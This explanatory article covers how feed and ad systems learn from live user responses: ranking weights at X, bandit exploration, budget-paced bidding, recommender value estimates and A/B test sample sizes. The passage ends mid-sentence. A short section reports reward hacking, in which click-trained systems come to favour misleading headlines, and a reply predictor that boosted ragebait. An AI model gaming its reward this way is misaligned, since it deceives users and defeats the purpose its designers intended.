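# Real-world outcome metrics as evaluators in engagement and advertising optimization

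## Learning from live human responses instead of a simulator

Engagement and advertising optimization means choosing what people see online according to what they do after seeing it. A social network holds far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, and many advertisers compete for each advertising slot, so software has to choose. The companies that run this software record clicks, purchases, viewing time and return visits, and they keep changing the software to increase them. No program can predict exactly how a person will respond, so the companies learn from the responses of live people.

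Game-playing programs learn under much easier conditions. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained a program, AlphaZero, to play chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million chess training games in nine hours, which is more than 1,300 a second. AlphaZero had the rules of chess but no human games to study. A learning program needs to know exactly which position follows from a move and whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss (recorded as +1, 0 or −1), and the rules determine both. After about four hours AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and it lost none of the games in a later 100-game match.

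The rules also let AlphaZero look ahead. Before each move in a training game, it ran 800 simulations, following lines of play forward and estimating how good the resulting positions were, then chose among the moves the simulations favoured. Training adjusted its neural network to bring its initial move suggestions closer to the moves the search favoured, and its predictions of the result closer to the actual result. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better examples for training the network.

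An engineer who wants to know whether a particular person will click on a particular video has no comparable simulator, so the company has to show the video and wait. A click may come within seconds and a purchase within days, but the company may never find out whether the person was glad to have seen the video. AlphaZero could return to the same position in a game and try a different move, but the company can't return a person to the moment before they watched a video, so it never sees what they would have done with another one.

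### The claim about simulators and verifiers

A simulator is a program that predicts what would follow an action, so that a learning system can try actions without taking them in the world. An automatic verifier is a program that decides reliably, and with little computation, whether an answer is correct. The rules of chess serve as both, and a proof checker serves as a verifier in mathematics. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by humans, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

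One could conclude from successes of this kind that systems combining learning with search or trial and error become very strong only where a simulator or an automatic verifier exists, and that they will therefore stay weak in open human affairs such as selling, persuading or negotiating. The evidence for the two parts of this conclusion is very unequal, because the first describes what has happened so far and the second is a forecast.

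Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, who built game-playing systems themselves, wrote in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that planning algorithms all relied on the rules of the game or an accurate simulator, which prevented their direct use in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), makes the same criticism of AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton list many successes, from backgammon and poker to StarCraft II, but conclude that agents of this type did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

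None of them concludes that the gap must stay open. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero, a program that did not need the game's rules for its search. It learned its own model of the game, in three parts. The first turned observations into an internal state, the second predicted the next state and the immediate reward after an action, and the third predicted which moves were promising and how well things would go from there. Using this learned model for its search, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

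MuZero weakens the claim, since it planned without being given a simulator, but it is unclear how far the result carries over to people. MuZero still trained on games that could be run as often as needed (20 billion frames of play in the main Atari experiment), and every score came from the real game. Its model was also deterministic, so it predicted a single consequence for each action, which fits chess better than human behavior. On Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that inaccuracy in the learned model may explain why planning helped less there than in Go. If so, errors in a model of a person would probably limit the value of planning even more.

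Silver and Sutton propose instead to score an AI system's answers by their consequences in the world. They object to the usual practice of asking an expert whether an answer looks good, because the system then cannot discover anything better than the expert would recognize. For a cake recipe, somebody would bake the cake and say whether it tasted good, rather than have an expert judge the recipe by reading it. The person who eats the cake is then part of the environment from which the system learns. The signals they suggest include profit, exam results, sales, visits and likes. They offer this as a programme for the future, and most of the successes they cite still come from games and mathematics.

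### Why feeds and advertising test the claim

Feeds and advertising systems already optimize sales, visits and likes. They have an enormous number of live responses to learn from, but no exact simulator of a person and no verifier that could certify a video as the right one to show. If trial and error needed a simulator or a verifier, years of it on live users should have achieved rather little.

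Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September 2026 (Meta, 2026). Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of that year, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026). One per cent of that advertising revenue is about $630 million a quarter, so even a small improvement can pay for a great deal of experimentation.

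The supply of trials is large too. In BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes a plan to merge the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram and advertising into one that would make "trillions of recommendations" each day. That number is not really comparable to 44 million games of chess, because each game contained many moves, with 800 simulations per move, and the rules never changed. Recommendations go to billions of different people, about items that may be a few hours old, and what a person wants can change within days.

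Revenue is weak evidence that the optimization works well, because it also depends on how many people use the apps, how much advertisers have to spend and what else they could buy. Meta's ad impressions rose 10% over the year and its average price per ad rose 14%, but neither figure shows how much better the system became at choosing ads. Measuring that requires comparing an old system with a new one over the same period.

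Strong results in feeds would show that learning from live people can work, but not how well it works on harder tasks. A feed mostly picks from items that already exist, and it often gets some response within seconds. Negotiating a contract or changing someone's politics takes longer and involves far more choice about what to say.

### Policy, reward and evaluator

The vocabulary in this section comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose what to show, bid or say. AlphaZero's policy picked chess moves, and a feed's policy picks the next video. The reward is the number the system is trained to increase. An evaluator, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a person's response, scores the system's outputs so that a person or program can improve them.

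In a feed, the user is the evaluator, but the company never has access to the user's full judgment. It has outcome metrics, which are numbers computed from what people do after seeing an output, such as clicks, purchases, time spent or return visits. Many of these are proxy metrics, which are quickly measured quantities used in place of the outcome that matters. For example, an advertiser may want customers who stay for years but measure clicks because they are available today.

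A chess system earns a +1 only by winning, which is the whole goal, whereas clicks in a feed can rise without serving the goal they stand in for. A headline that promises something the article does not contain will collect clicks from people who then feel cheated. A system that learns to favour such headlines is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways its designers did not intend. A system trained on clicks can learn this because misleading headlines get more clicks, even if nobody intends the deception.

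It matters who picks the reward. Silver and Sutton imagine the user guiding it. For example, a person asks for help with fitness, and the system builds a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then uses the person's later satisfaction to correct the reward if it was badly chosen. In commercial feeds and advertising, the company picks the metrics and advertisers specify what they will pay for. Users influence the reward mainly through their behaviour.

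Exploration means showing options whose value is uncertain to learn about them. A system that only shows what has done well before will miss new videos that would have done better. AlphaZero explored by adding random noise to its move probabilities at the start of each search, and a bad move wasted a fraction of a second of computing. When a feed explores, somebody may see a dull video, or an advertiser's ad may go to the wrong person. Companies therefore have a reason to explore less than a game-playing program would.

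### Two loops

Live responses improve these systems through two separate loops. In one, the company continually retrains its models on individual responses, which no employee reviews. Each time someone sees an item, the system records the item, the person and what the person did. Training on these records changes the model's predictions about the next person and item, and formulas use those predictions to order a feed or set an ad bid.

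In the other loop, an engineer proposes a change to the system itself, such as a new type of model or a greater weight on comments. The company then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares outcome metrics. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Smaller effects take more users to detect. Managers decide whether to launch the change by looking at the lift, the relative change in a metric between the new version and the old one.

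DeepMind faced a similar choice with its game programs. In AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, a newly trained player replaced the best previous one only if it won 55% of the games between them. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero and updated one network continually. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40. The test was apparently unnecessary in Go because training and testing used the same measure, winning. A company with a feed has more reason to keep a separate test. Its models may train on clicks while its experiments also track return visits or complaints, so the experiments can catch damage that training on clicks would miss. They catch only what the company has chosen to measure, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to give up a gain in clicks.

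In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta said that its ad models and AI-driven understanding of users had contributed to an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions, TheWrap reported. Conversions are actions that advertisers pay for, such as purchases or app installations. An early trial on Instagram, which used language models to infer what users like, raised one type of conversion by 1%. Video viewing time on Facebook rose 9% worldwide over the year and more than 10% in the United States and Canada, where Meta credited improved ranking.

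A company has an incentive to show investors its best numbers, and "contributed to" allows for other causes. A year-on-year rise in viewing time also includes the effects of new videos and new users, as well as ranking. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that trial and error achieves almost nothing without a simulator. They fit better with the weaker claim that learning from live people works but has limits that learning chess does not.

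### Noise, delay and the choice of metric

People respond differently to the same item for reasons that have nothing to do with the system, so a small real improvement is hard to tell from chance. The outcomes that matter most, such as whether a person still uses the service a year later, are often known only long after the company has to decide. The system improves whatever the company measures, so anything the metric leaves out can get worse while the metric improves.

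Meta's results for the same quarter include a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general that resolves litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. The agreement does not establish that the feeds caused harm, but if they did, the harm would not have shown up in the data of a system that trained on clicks and viewing time.

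## How predicted clicks and purchases set feeds and ad bids

Clicks and viewing time shape a feed through predictions. When someone opens an app, the software estimates how likely that person is to respond to each candidate post in various ways, then orders the posts by those estimates. Advertising systems make similar estimates but convert them into bids for the chance to show an ad.

Most companies keep the details secret. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception. It published some of its ranking code in 2023 and more in 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network to have opened any of its recommendation algorithm, though researchers found the January 2026 release of little help in understanding how X works. A much fuller release on 13 August 2026 added the numbers the ranking uses. X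 still held back the systems that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

### From a request to a ranked feed

A feed request starts with retrieval, which narrows millions of posts to a number small enough to rank closely. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security site, describes how X does this. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows, while Phoenix and SimClusters look for posts from other accounts. Phoenix represents the person and each post as lists of numbers and looks for posts whose lists match the person's, which is quick but crude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, counts a few thousand candidates after retrieval. Ranking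 keeps 50 of them, and 35 reach the screen, with the other 15 held as spares because a later safety check may remove some posts.

Phoenix also has a ranking model that predicts how the person would respond to each remaining post. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance of a like, a reply, a block or a report, and how many seconds the person would look at it. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

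Models of this kind learn from a log of past responses. If the model predicted a reply with probability p, the standard training method applies a penalty of −log(p) when the person replied and −log(1 − p) when they did not. If 30 out of 1,000 similar people reply to similar posts, the total penalty is smallest at p = 3%, so training pushes the prediction towards that frequency.

The system still has to turn many predictions into one order. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

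score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Consider two posts and only two responses.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Post A ranks above post B if likes and replies count equally, but post B ranks higher once a reply counts for more than three likes. The model's estimates of what the reader will do are the same in both cases, so the change in order comes only from how much people at the company decide each response is worth.

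X then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep progressively less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75%, and another step spreads out similar posts. With these rules, X accepts slightly less predicted engagement in exchange for variety.

Finally, the feed shows the posts, the log records what the person does, and the company retrains the model on the new records. On X, a complaint affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, Antipov reports. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have less influence on recommendations, although their reports could still affect X's other systems, such as moderation.

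### How X has set the weights

Twitter's 2023 weights favoured conversation heavily. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, passed on an early reading in which one reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. An updated list, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduced, gave 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile. The August 2026 release contains these weights, among others:

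| Predicted response | Weight, as listed by Antipov |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Likes and reposts have the same weights as in 2023, but the weight of a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5. A reply now counts ten times as much as a like, and at that ratio post B wins. The change is hard to interpret because X also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

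The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will respond in a given way. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so reports would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. After the release, some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. With X's weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If the model also predicted a 0.05% chance that the viewer would report post B, its score would fall by 0.117 and B would drop below A.

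Viewing time is a more doubtful signal, because people often look at things they would not choose to see more of. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence of such signals from the 2023 formula, on the grounds that they amplify trashy posts that people stare at but would never share. X's 2026 formula, however, adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing. By the weights alone, ten seconds count as much as an 8% chance of a like, but the true influence depends on how the model scales its predictions.

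Replies have a similar problem, because a model can predict a 3% chance of a reply without predicting whether the reply will be friendly. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get attention. X had responded by raising the reply weight, but only for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other. Bier called this a "15x boost", but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large. Bier also claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer doubted this based on their own feed.

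### Why a feed has to explore

The log contains responses only to items the feed showed, so mistaken estimates can persist. Suppose 5% of readers would click on a new article, and the system shows it to 20 people. There is a 36% chance that none of them clicks. If that happens, a system that always shows the article with the highest estimated click rate would estimate this one's rate at zero and never show it again, so no later data could correct the error.

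One remedy is to pick an article at random for a small share of visits and the apparent best one for the rest. This method, known as ε-greedy, is simple, but it keeps showing articles that have already done badly. Upper confidence bound methods instead add a bonus to each article's estimated click-through rate, with a larger bonus for less certain estimates. If one article has an estimated rate of 5%, plus or minus half a point, and another has 4%, plus or minus two points, the method shows the second, because its rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, compared with 5.5% for the first. The system then soon learns from readers' clicks whether the second article is good.

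*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied this idea to individual readers. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, where a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while paying for every attempt. In a contextual bandit, the system also gets information about the person before each choice. It observes the reader and the available articles, picks an article, sees whether the reader clicks, and updates its estimates. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the number of clicks lost compared with always choosing the best article for each reader.

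Their algorithm, LinUCB, describes a reader by a short list of numbers, x, and assumes that the chance of a click on an article is a weighted sum of those numbers. It estimates the weights, θ, from past clicks, then shows the article with the highest value of

θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated chance of a click, and the second is the bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records the readers who have already seen the article. The bonus is large if few of them resembled the current reader, and it shrinks as more similar readers see the article. The constant α sets how strongly the system explores.

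Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from the main news panel of Yahoo's front page. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo had shown articles picked at random from a pool that human editors kept up to date. The researchers went through about 36 million logged events from one week and kept only those where the algorithm's choice matched the article Yahoo had shown. Because Yahoo had chosen at random, the matching events were a fair sample, and the researchers could test the algorithm without running it on live readers. They chose this method over simulating readers because they expected errors in the simulator to bias the result.

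LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored differences between readers, and its advantage grew when there was less data. Among simpler methods that treated all readers alike, ε-greedy got 33% more clicks than random choice on the visits used for learning, while an upper confidence bound method got 57% more. On the remaining visits, where each method showed its best article, both got about 60% more. With plenty of data, then, better exploration mostly reduced the clicks lost during learning. With only 1% of the data, it also led to better choices afterwards.

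These are large gains for a system that summarized each reader in a handful of numbers. But the test measured clicks on single visits and assumed that each visit was independent of the others, so it could not have detected readers growing tired of one kind of article over several weeks.

X explores cautiously. It can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the 15th or 16th place, halfway down the feed. The code also contains a bandit method for choosing that post, but it is off by default, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Fewer people scroll that far, so exploring there presumably does less harm, but X also learns less from it.

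### Systems that generate recommendations

Recent systems merge some of these steps. In 2025 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced OneRec, which gives every video a short code. A transformer takes the codes of the videos a person has watched and generates the codes of the videos to show next, much as a language model continues a sentence, so a single model handles both retrieval and ranking. X's Phoenix also uses the architecture of a language model, but it still passes separate predictions to a formula with explicit weights.

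Kuaishou's engineers also wanted to train OneRec on comparisons between better and worse lists of videos, but a person sees only one list per request, so nobody knows how they would have responded to a different one. The engineers therefore used a reward model, a model trained to predict human judgments or behaviour, to score alternative lists, and trained OneRec to favour the lists with higher scores. Between rounds of live data, these predicted responses replace real ones. If the reward model overrates some kind of video, OneRec will probably learn to recommend more of it until new responses from viewers correct the mistake.

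In 2026 Meta launched its Generative Recommender, which uses a language model to analyse ad content and people's preferences and choose an ad for a given person, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*. Meta also expanded GEM, its generative model for recommending ads, to combine data from different platforms. A language model could be especially useful for a new ad because it can draw on the ad's text before anybody has clicked on it, though Meta still has to show the ad to find out whether the model's prediction was right.

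### From a predicted purchase to a bid

An automatic auction usually decides which ad fills an available advertising slot. Software places the bids because a person could not examine each slot in time. The advertiser states what a conversion, such as a sale, is worth, and a model predicts how likely the viewer is to convert. An impression, or one showing of the ad, is then worth the value of a conversion times that probability. If a sale is worth $40 and the chance of a sale is 1%, the impression is worth $0.40. This assumes that the ad would cause the sale, which is often untrue.

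If a model doubled every predicted probability, the order of posts in a feed would stay the same, but an advertiser would value a $0.40 impression at $0.80 and could overpay. Advertisers are also more likely to win auctions for impressions their models have overvalued, so these errors tend to be more common among the impressions they buy. Some purchases happen days after the ad is shown, which makes accurate prediction harder.

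In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser with no budget limit maximizes profit by bidding exactly what the impression is worth. A lower bid can lose an impression that was available for less than its value, and a higher bid can win one at a price above its value. With a limited budget, the best bid changes because money spent on one impression can't be spent on a better one later.

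The budget problem has a neat solution. Let v be the value of an impression to the advertiser and c the highest competing bid, which is the price of winning. The advertiser wants to choose the impressions that maximize the total of v, subject to the total of c not exceeding the budget B. The standard method is to put a charge, λ, on every dollar spent, which turns the problem into maximizing

(sum of v over the impressions won) − λ × (sum of c over the impressions won − B)

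The term λB is the same whichever impressions the advertiser wins, so it does not affect the choice. Each impression won adds v − λc to the rest of the objective, so an impression is worth winning exactly when v > λc, that is, when its price c is below v/λ. A bid of v/λ in a second-price auction wins in exactly those cases, so an advertiser with the right λ can bid v/λ every time without knowing the competing bid.

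If λ is 1.25, the bid for the $0.40 impression is $0.32. The multiplier acts as a minimum return, so the advertiser buys only impressions that bring at least $1.25 of value per dollar. Suppose the budget is $0.50 and three impressions are worth $0.40, $0.60 and $0.30, with highest competing bids of $0.20, $0.50 and $0.20. Dividing the values by 1.25 gives bids of $0.32, $0.48 and $0.24, which win the first and third impressions for $0.40 in total and bring $0.70 of value. Spending the whole budget on the most valuable impression would have brought only $0.60.

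The derivation assumes that the advertiser cares only about total value within the budget, so λ can fall below 1 when the budget is generous, and the advertiser then bids more than an impression is worth. An advertiser that cares about value minus cost uses a formula of the same form, but its multiplier never falls below 1. The formula fails in the first-price auctions that some advertising markets use. The winner there pays its own bid, so a bidder also has to estimate how far it can lower its bid and still win.

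### Pacing and auction simulators

The right multiplier depends on prices and impressions later in the day, which nobody knows in the morning, so pacing software finds the multiplier by trial and error. It compares spending so far with a plan and raises the multiplier when spending runs ahead, which lowers the bids. For example, a campaign with a budget of $100 might plan to spend half by noon. If it has already spent $60, the software could raise the multiplier from 1.25 to 1.6, and the bid for the $0.40 impression would fall from $0.32 to $0.25. If it has spent only $40, the software should lower the multiplier.

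This is learning from live feedback, but the feedback is about prices and spending, which can be measured easily and almost at once. A poor multiplier can still waste a lot of money, since a campaign that spends its budget by noon misses every cheap impression in the evening. Researchers therefore have good reason to test bidding methods in simulation first.

They can do this because an auction has exact rules, so a program given all the bids can work out who wins and what they pay. AuctionNet, a test environment that researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere released in 2024, combines an auction program with a model that generates artificial advertising opportunities and a set of automated bidders that compete for them. In generative auto-bidding, researchers train a model on records of past campaigns to produce a whole sequence of bidding decisions likely to yield a high total value. They can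 test such a model in simulated auctions before it spends real money.

Advertising has good simulators of the auction, though they need assumptions about how rivals will bid. Whether a simulated person buys something depends on a predicted probability, which comes from data on real people and can be wrong. Researchers can use such a simulator to test whether one method spends a budget better than another, assuming the predictions are right, but they can check that assumption only with live responses.

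### How well the predictions work

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public estimates of what a large recommender achieves. It estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. All the researchers had worked for Netflix, as employees or as a paid contractor. The effect is hard to estimate because a good recommender shows people what they might well have watched anyway, so one can't credit it with every recommended film they watch.

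The researchers built a model of viewers' choices to separate the two. In the model, a title's appeal depends on how well it matches the viewer's taste, inferred from their viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix already randomizes its recommendations somewhat to explore, and the researchers used this variation to estimate the bonus. The data covered about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025, with roughly 7,000 titles to choose from.

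A five-week randomized experiment tested the model. Each of the eight groups had about a million users and saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or series, and fewer from the rest. The model predicted how viewing would move between titles or away from Netflix. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

The researchers then used the model to simulate other recommenders. Engagement, meaning the chance that a person watches something on a given day, would fall by 16% with random recommendations and by 12% if everybody saw the most popular titles. It would fall by 4% with matrix factorization, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier. This method describes each viewer and each title with a short list of numbers and recommends the titles that best match the viewer. Recommending the most popular titles or using matrix factorization would also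 concentrate viewing on far fewer titles.

If today's engagement is set at 100, it would be 96 with matrix factorization, 88 with popularity-based recommendations and 84 with random ones. Moving from popularity to matrix factorization, a fairly basic form of personalization, therefore accounts for half of the total gain over random choice, and a further decade of work added a quarter. People would still watch a great deal with random recommendations because they can search for titles and continue series they have already started.

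Zielnicki and colleagues simulated all three alternatives instead of testing them on live users, so the percentages depend on the choice model. The matrix factorization was also a plain, untuned version, which may make the current system look better. But they think they probably underestimated the losses, since people would come to trust a worse recommender less. They decline to draw firm conclusions about whether viewers are better off.

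The study also shows why a raw count of successful recommendations would mislead. People who receive a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average person who does not. About 51% of that difference comes from Netflix picking people who were already more inclined to watch the title. Another 42% is because those people respond more strongly than others to seeing it recommended, and only 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone. Moderately popular titles gain the most from this targeting.

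The recent figures for advertising come from Meta's statements to investors. Meta claimed in January 2026 that a new model on Instagram had raised conversion rates by 3%, Social Media Today reported. In its third-quarter results, it credited the Generative Recommender with nearly 2% more conversions in targeted groups on Facebook. It credited the expansion of GEM with 1.7% more conversions for campaigns that send people outside Meta's apps and 9.6% more conversions inside apps, according to AdExchanger. These are a company's claims about its own products, and the press accounts give no sample sizes or margins of error and do not make clear how the individual gains relate to the 15.7% rise in conversions that Meta reported for the same quarter.

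Meta's rate of improvement can't be compared directly with Netflix's, because conversions and days with some viewing are very different outcomes. Ten launches that each added 2% to conversions would compound to about 22% only if their gains did not overlap or fade. None of Meta's figures compares its present ad system with the one it ran ten years ago.

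## A/B tests and the number of people needed to see an effect

Daily totals at Meta would not reveal a 2% rise in conversions, because sales vary by more than that with weekends, holidays and the news. An A/B test avoids this problem because its two groups use the old and new versions at the same time, so outside events affect both alike. But effects in a mature product are usually small, and detecting them takes a very large number of people.

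### From random assignment to a launch decision

Suppose an engineer at a shopping site has built a new ranking model. The team picks a main metric, such as the share of visitors who click on a product, and decides how small an improvement it wants to detect. These choices determine how many people the test needs, and therefore how long it has to run. Software then assigns each visitor to version A, the old model, or version B, the new one, usually by hashing the visitor's user ID into an effectively random number. The same ID always gives the same number, so returning visitors see the same version.

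At the end, the team checks that the split came out as planned. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, in which rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to have an effect of −15%. The staff found this implausibly large and asked an outside statistician to investigate. A bug had caused the new version's share of the data to drift between 50% and 100% instead of staying at 50%, so the two groups were not comparable and the result was invalid.

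If the split is sound, the team compares the averages of the two groups and calculates a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. An interval from 0.2% to 1.4% suggests a real improvement of uncertain size. An interval from −0.5% to 0.7% leaves open whether the new model helps or hurts.

Managers then decide whether to launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that test results are only one input to this decision, which often also depends on judgments about costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. For example, a company might reject a model that raises clicks by 0.1% but doubles the computing bill.

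Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, too short to measure lasting changes in people's habits.

If each test lasts two weeks, 100,000 tests a year means nearly 4,000 are running at any moment. Companies can run this many because one person can be in many tests at once. If the software assigns people to each test independently, both arms of one test contain about the same share of people getting the new version in any other test. The other tests then affect both arms about equally, unless two changes interact, as when each works well alone but they clash on the same page.

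### The sample-size rule

The number of people a test needs depends on how noisy the metric is and how small an effect the team wants to detect. Kohavi and colleagues give a standard rule of thumb:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, δ is the difference between the two averages that the team wants to detect, and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much the outcome varies from person to person. The rule assumes 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. It also assumes a significance threshold of 0.05, meaning a change with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one.

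The 16 comes from the size of random errors. With n people in each arm, the measured difference has a standard error, or typical random error, of σ√(2/n). A result counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference δ is 2.8 standard errors, the measured difference will be significant 80% of the time, because random error lowers it by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and 15.7 rounds to 16.

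If a share p of people click, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). Say 2% of people click and the team wants to detect a 1% lift, from 2% to 2.02%. Then σ² is 0.0196 and δ is 0.0002, so the test needs about 7.8 million people in each arm. If the outcome is a purchase that only 0.1% of people make, a 1% lift takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.101%, and the test needs about 160 million people in each arm.

| Share of people who respond | People per arm for a 5% lift | For a 1% lift | For a 0.3% lift |
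|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58,000 | 1.4 million | 16 million |
| 2% | 310,000 | 7.8 million | 87 million |
| 0.1% | 6.4 million | 160 million | 1.8 billion |

Because the rule squares δ, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The largest test in the table would need about 3.6 billion people across its two arms, nearly everyone who uses Meta's apps on a given day. Running a test longer helps somewhat, since more people turn up and a larger share of them click or buy at least once.

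These numbers are so large partly because one response carries so little information. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an event has probability p, finding out whether it happened gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is about 0.14 bits for a 2% click rate and 0.011 bits for a 0.1% purchase rate, because the answer is nearly always the expected "no". Even these are upper limits on what a response can tell the team about its change, since whether somebody clicks depends mostly on the person and very little on the version. The 15.7 million people in the click test supply at most 2.2 million bits, and the team uses them to answer roughly one yes-or-no question.

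Improvements are much easier to detect in games. By the same standard, it takes about 800 games to tell a player that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50%, and AlphaZero played that many training games in less than a second.

### Why advertisers rarely know their returns

Purchases are rare and vary widely in size, which makes the returns to advertising especially hard to measure. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomized tests of ad campaigns that large US retailers and financial firms had run with Yahoo, at a total cost of $2.8 million. The standard deviation of sales, σ, was typically about ten times the average, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

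Lewis and Rao work through a typical retail campaign that costs $0.14 per person. The retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so the ads have to raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return. Sales average $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. By the rule of thumb, a test needs about 735,000 people in each arm to tell this very successful campaign from one that had no effect. They calculate that a test with 200,000 people in total would miss the effect 74% of the time.

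Advertisers usually want to know the return on their ads, not just whether the ads had an effect. The difference between a 10% return and breaking even is only 2.8 cents of sales per person, and detecting it would take about 115 million people in each arm. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval for the return more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% or gained 70%.

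Because the feedback is this weak, a firm can keep a badly chosen advertising budget for years. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising. They caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. The campaigns they studied date from 2007 to 2011. If better targeting has since increased the effect per person, the effect would now be easier to detect.

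A platform can detect smaller effects than most of its advertisers can because it can pool data from all of them. Meta can plausibly detect a 2% rise in conversions across its ad system while an individual advertiser can't tell whether its own campaign paid off. But the conversions Meta counts may include purchases that people would have made without seeing an ad.

### Using data from before the test

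A test can use fewer people if the analysis corrects for differences between them that existed before the test. Someone who watched videos for four hours a day last month will probably watch a lot this month too, whichever version they get. If chance puts slightly more heavy viewers in one arm, that arm looks better for reasons unrelated to the new version.

CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data", removes much of this noise. Let X be a person's viewing time before the test and Y their viewing time during it. The analyst replaces Y with

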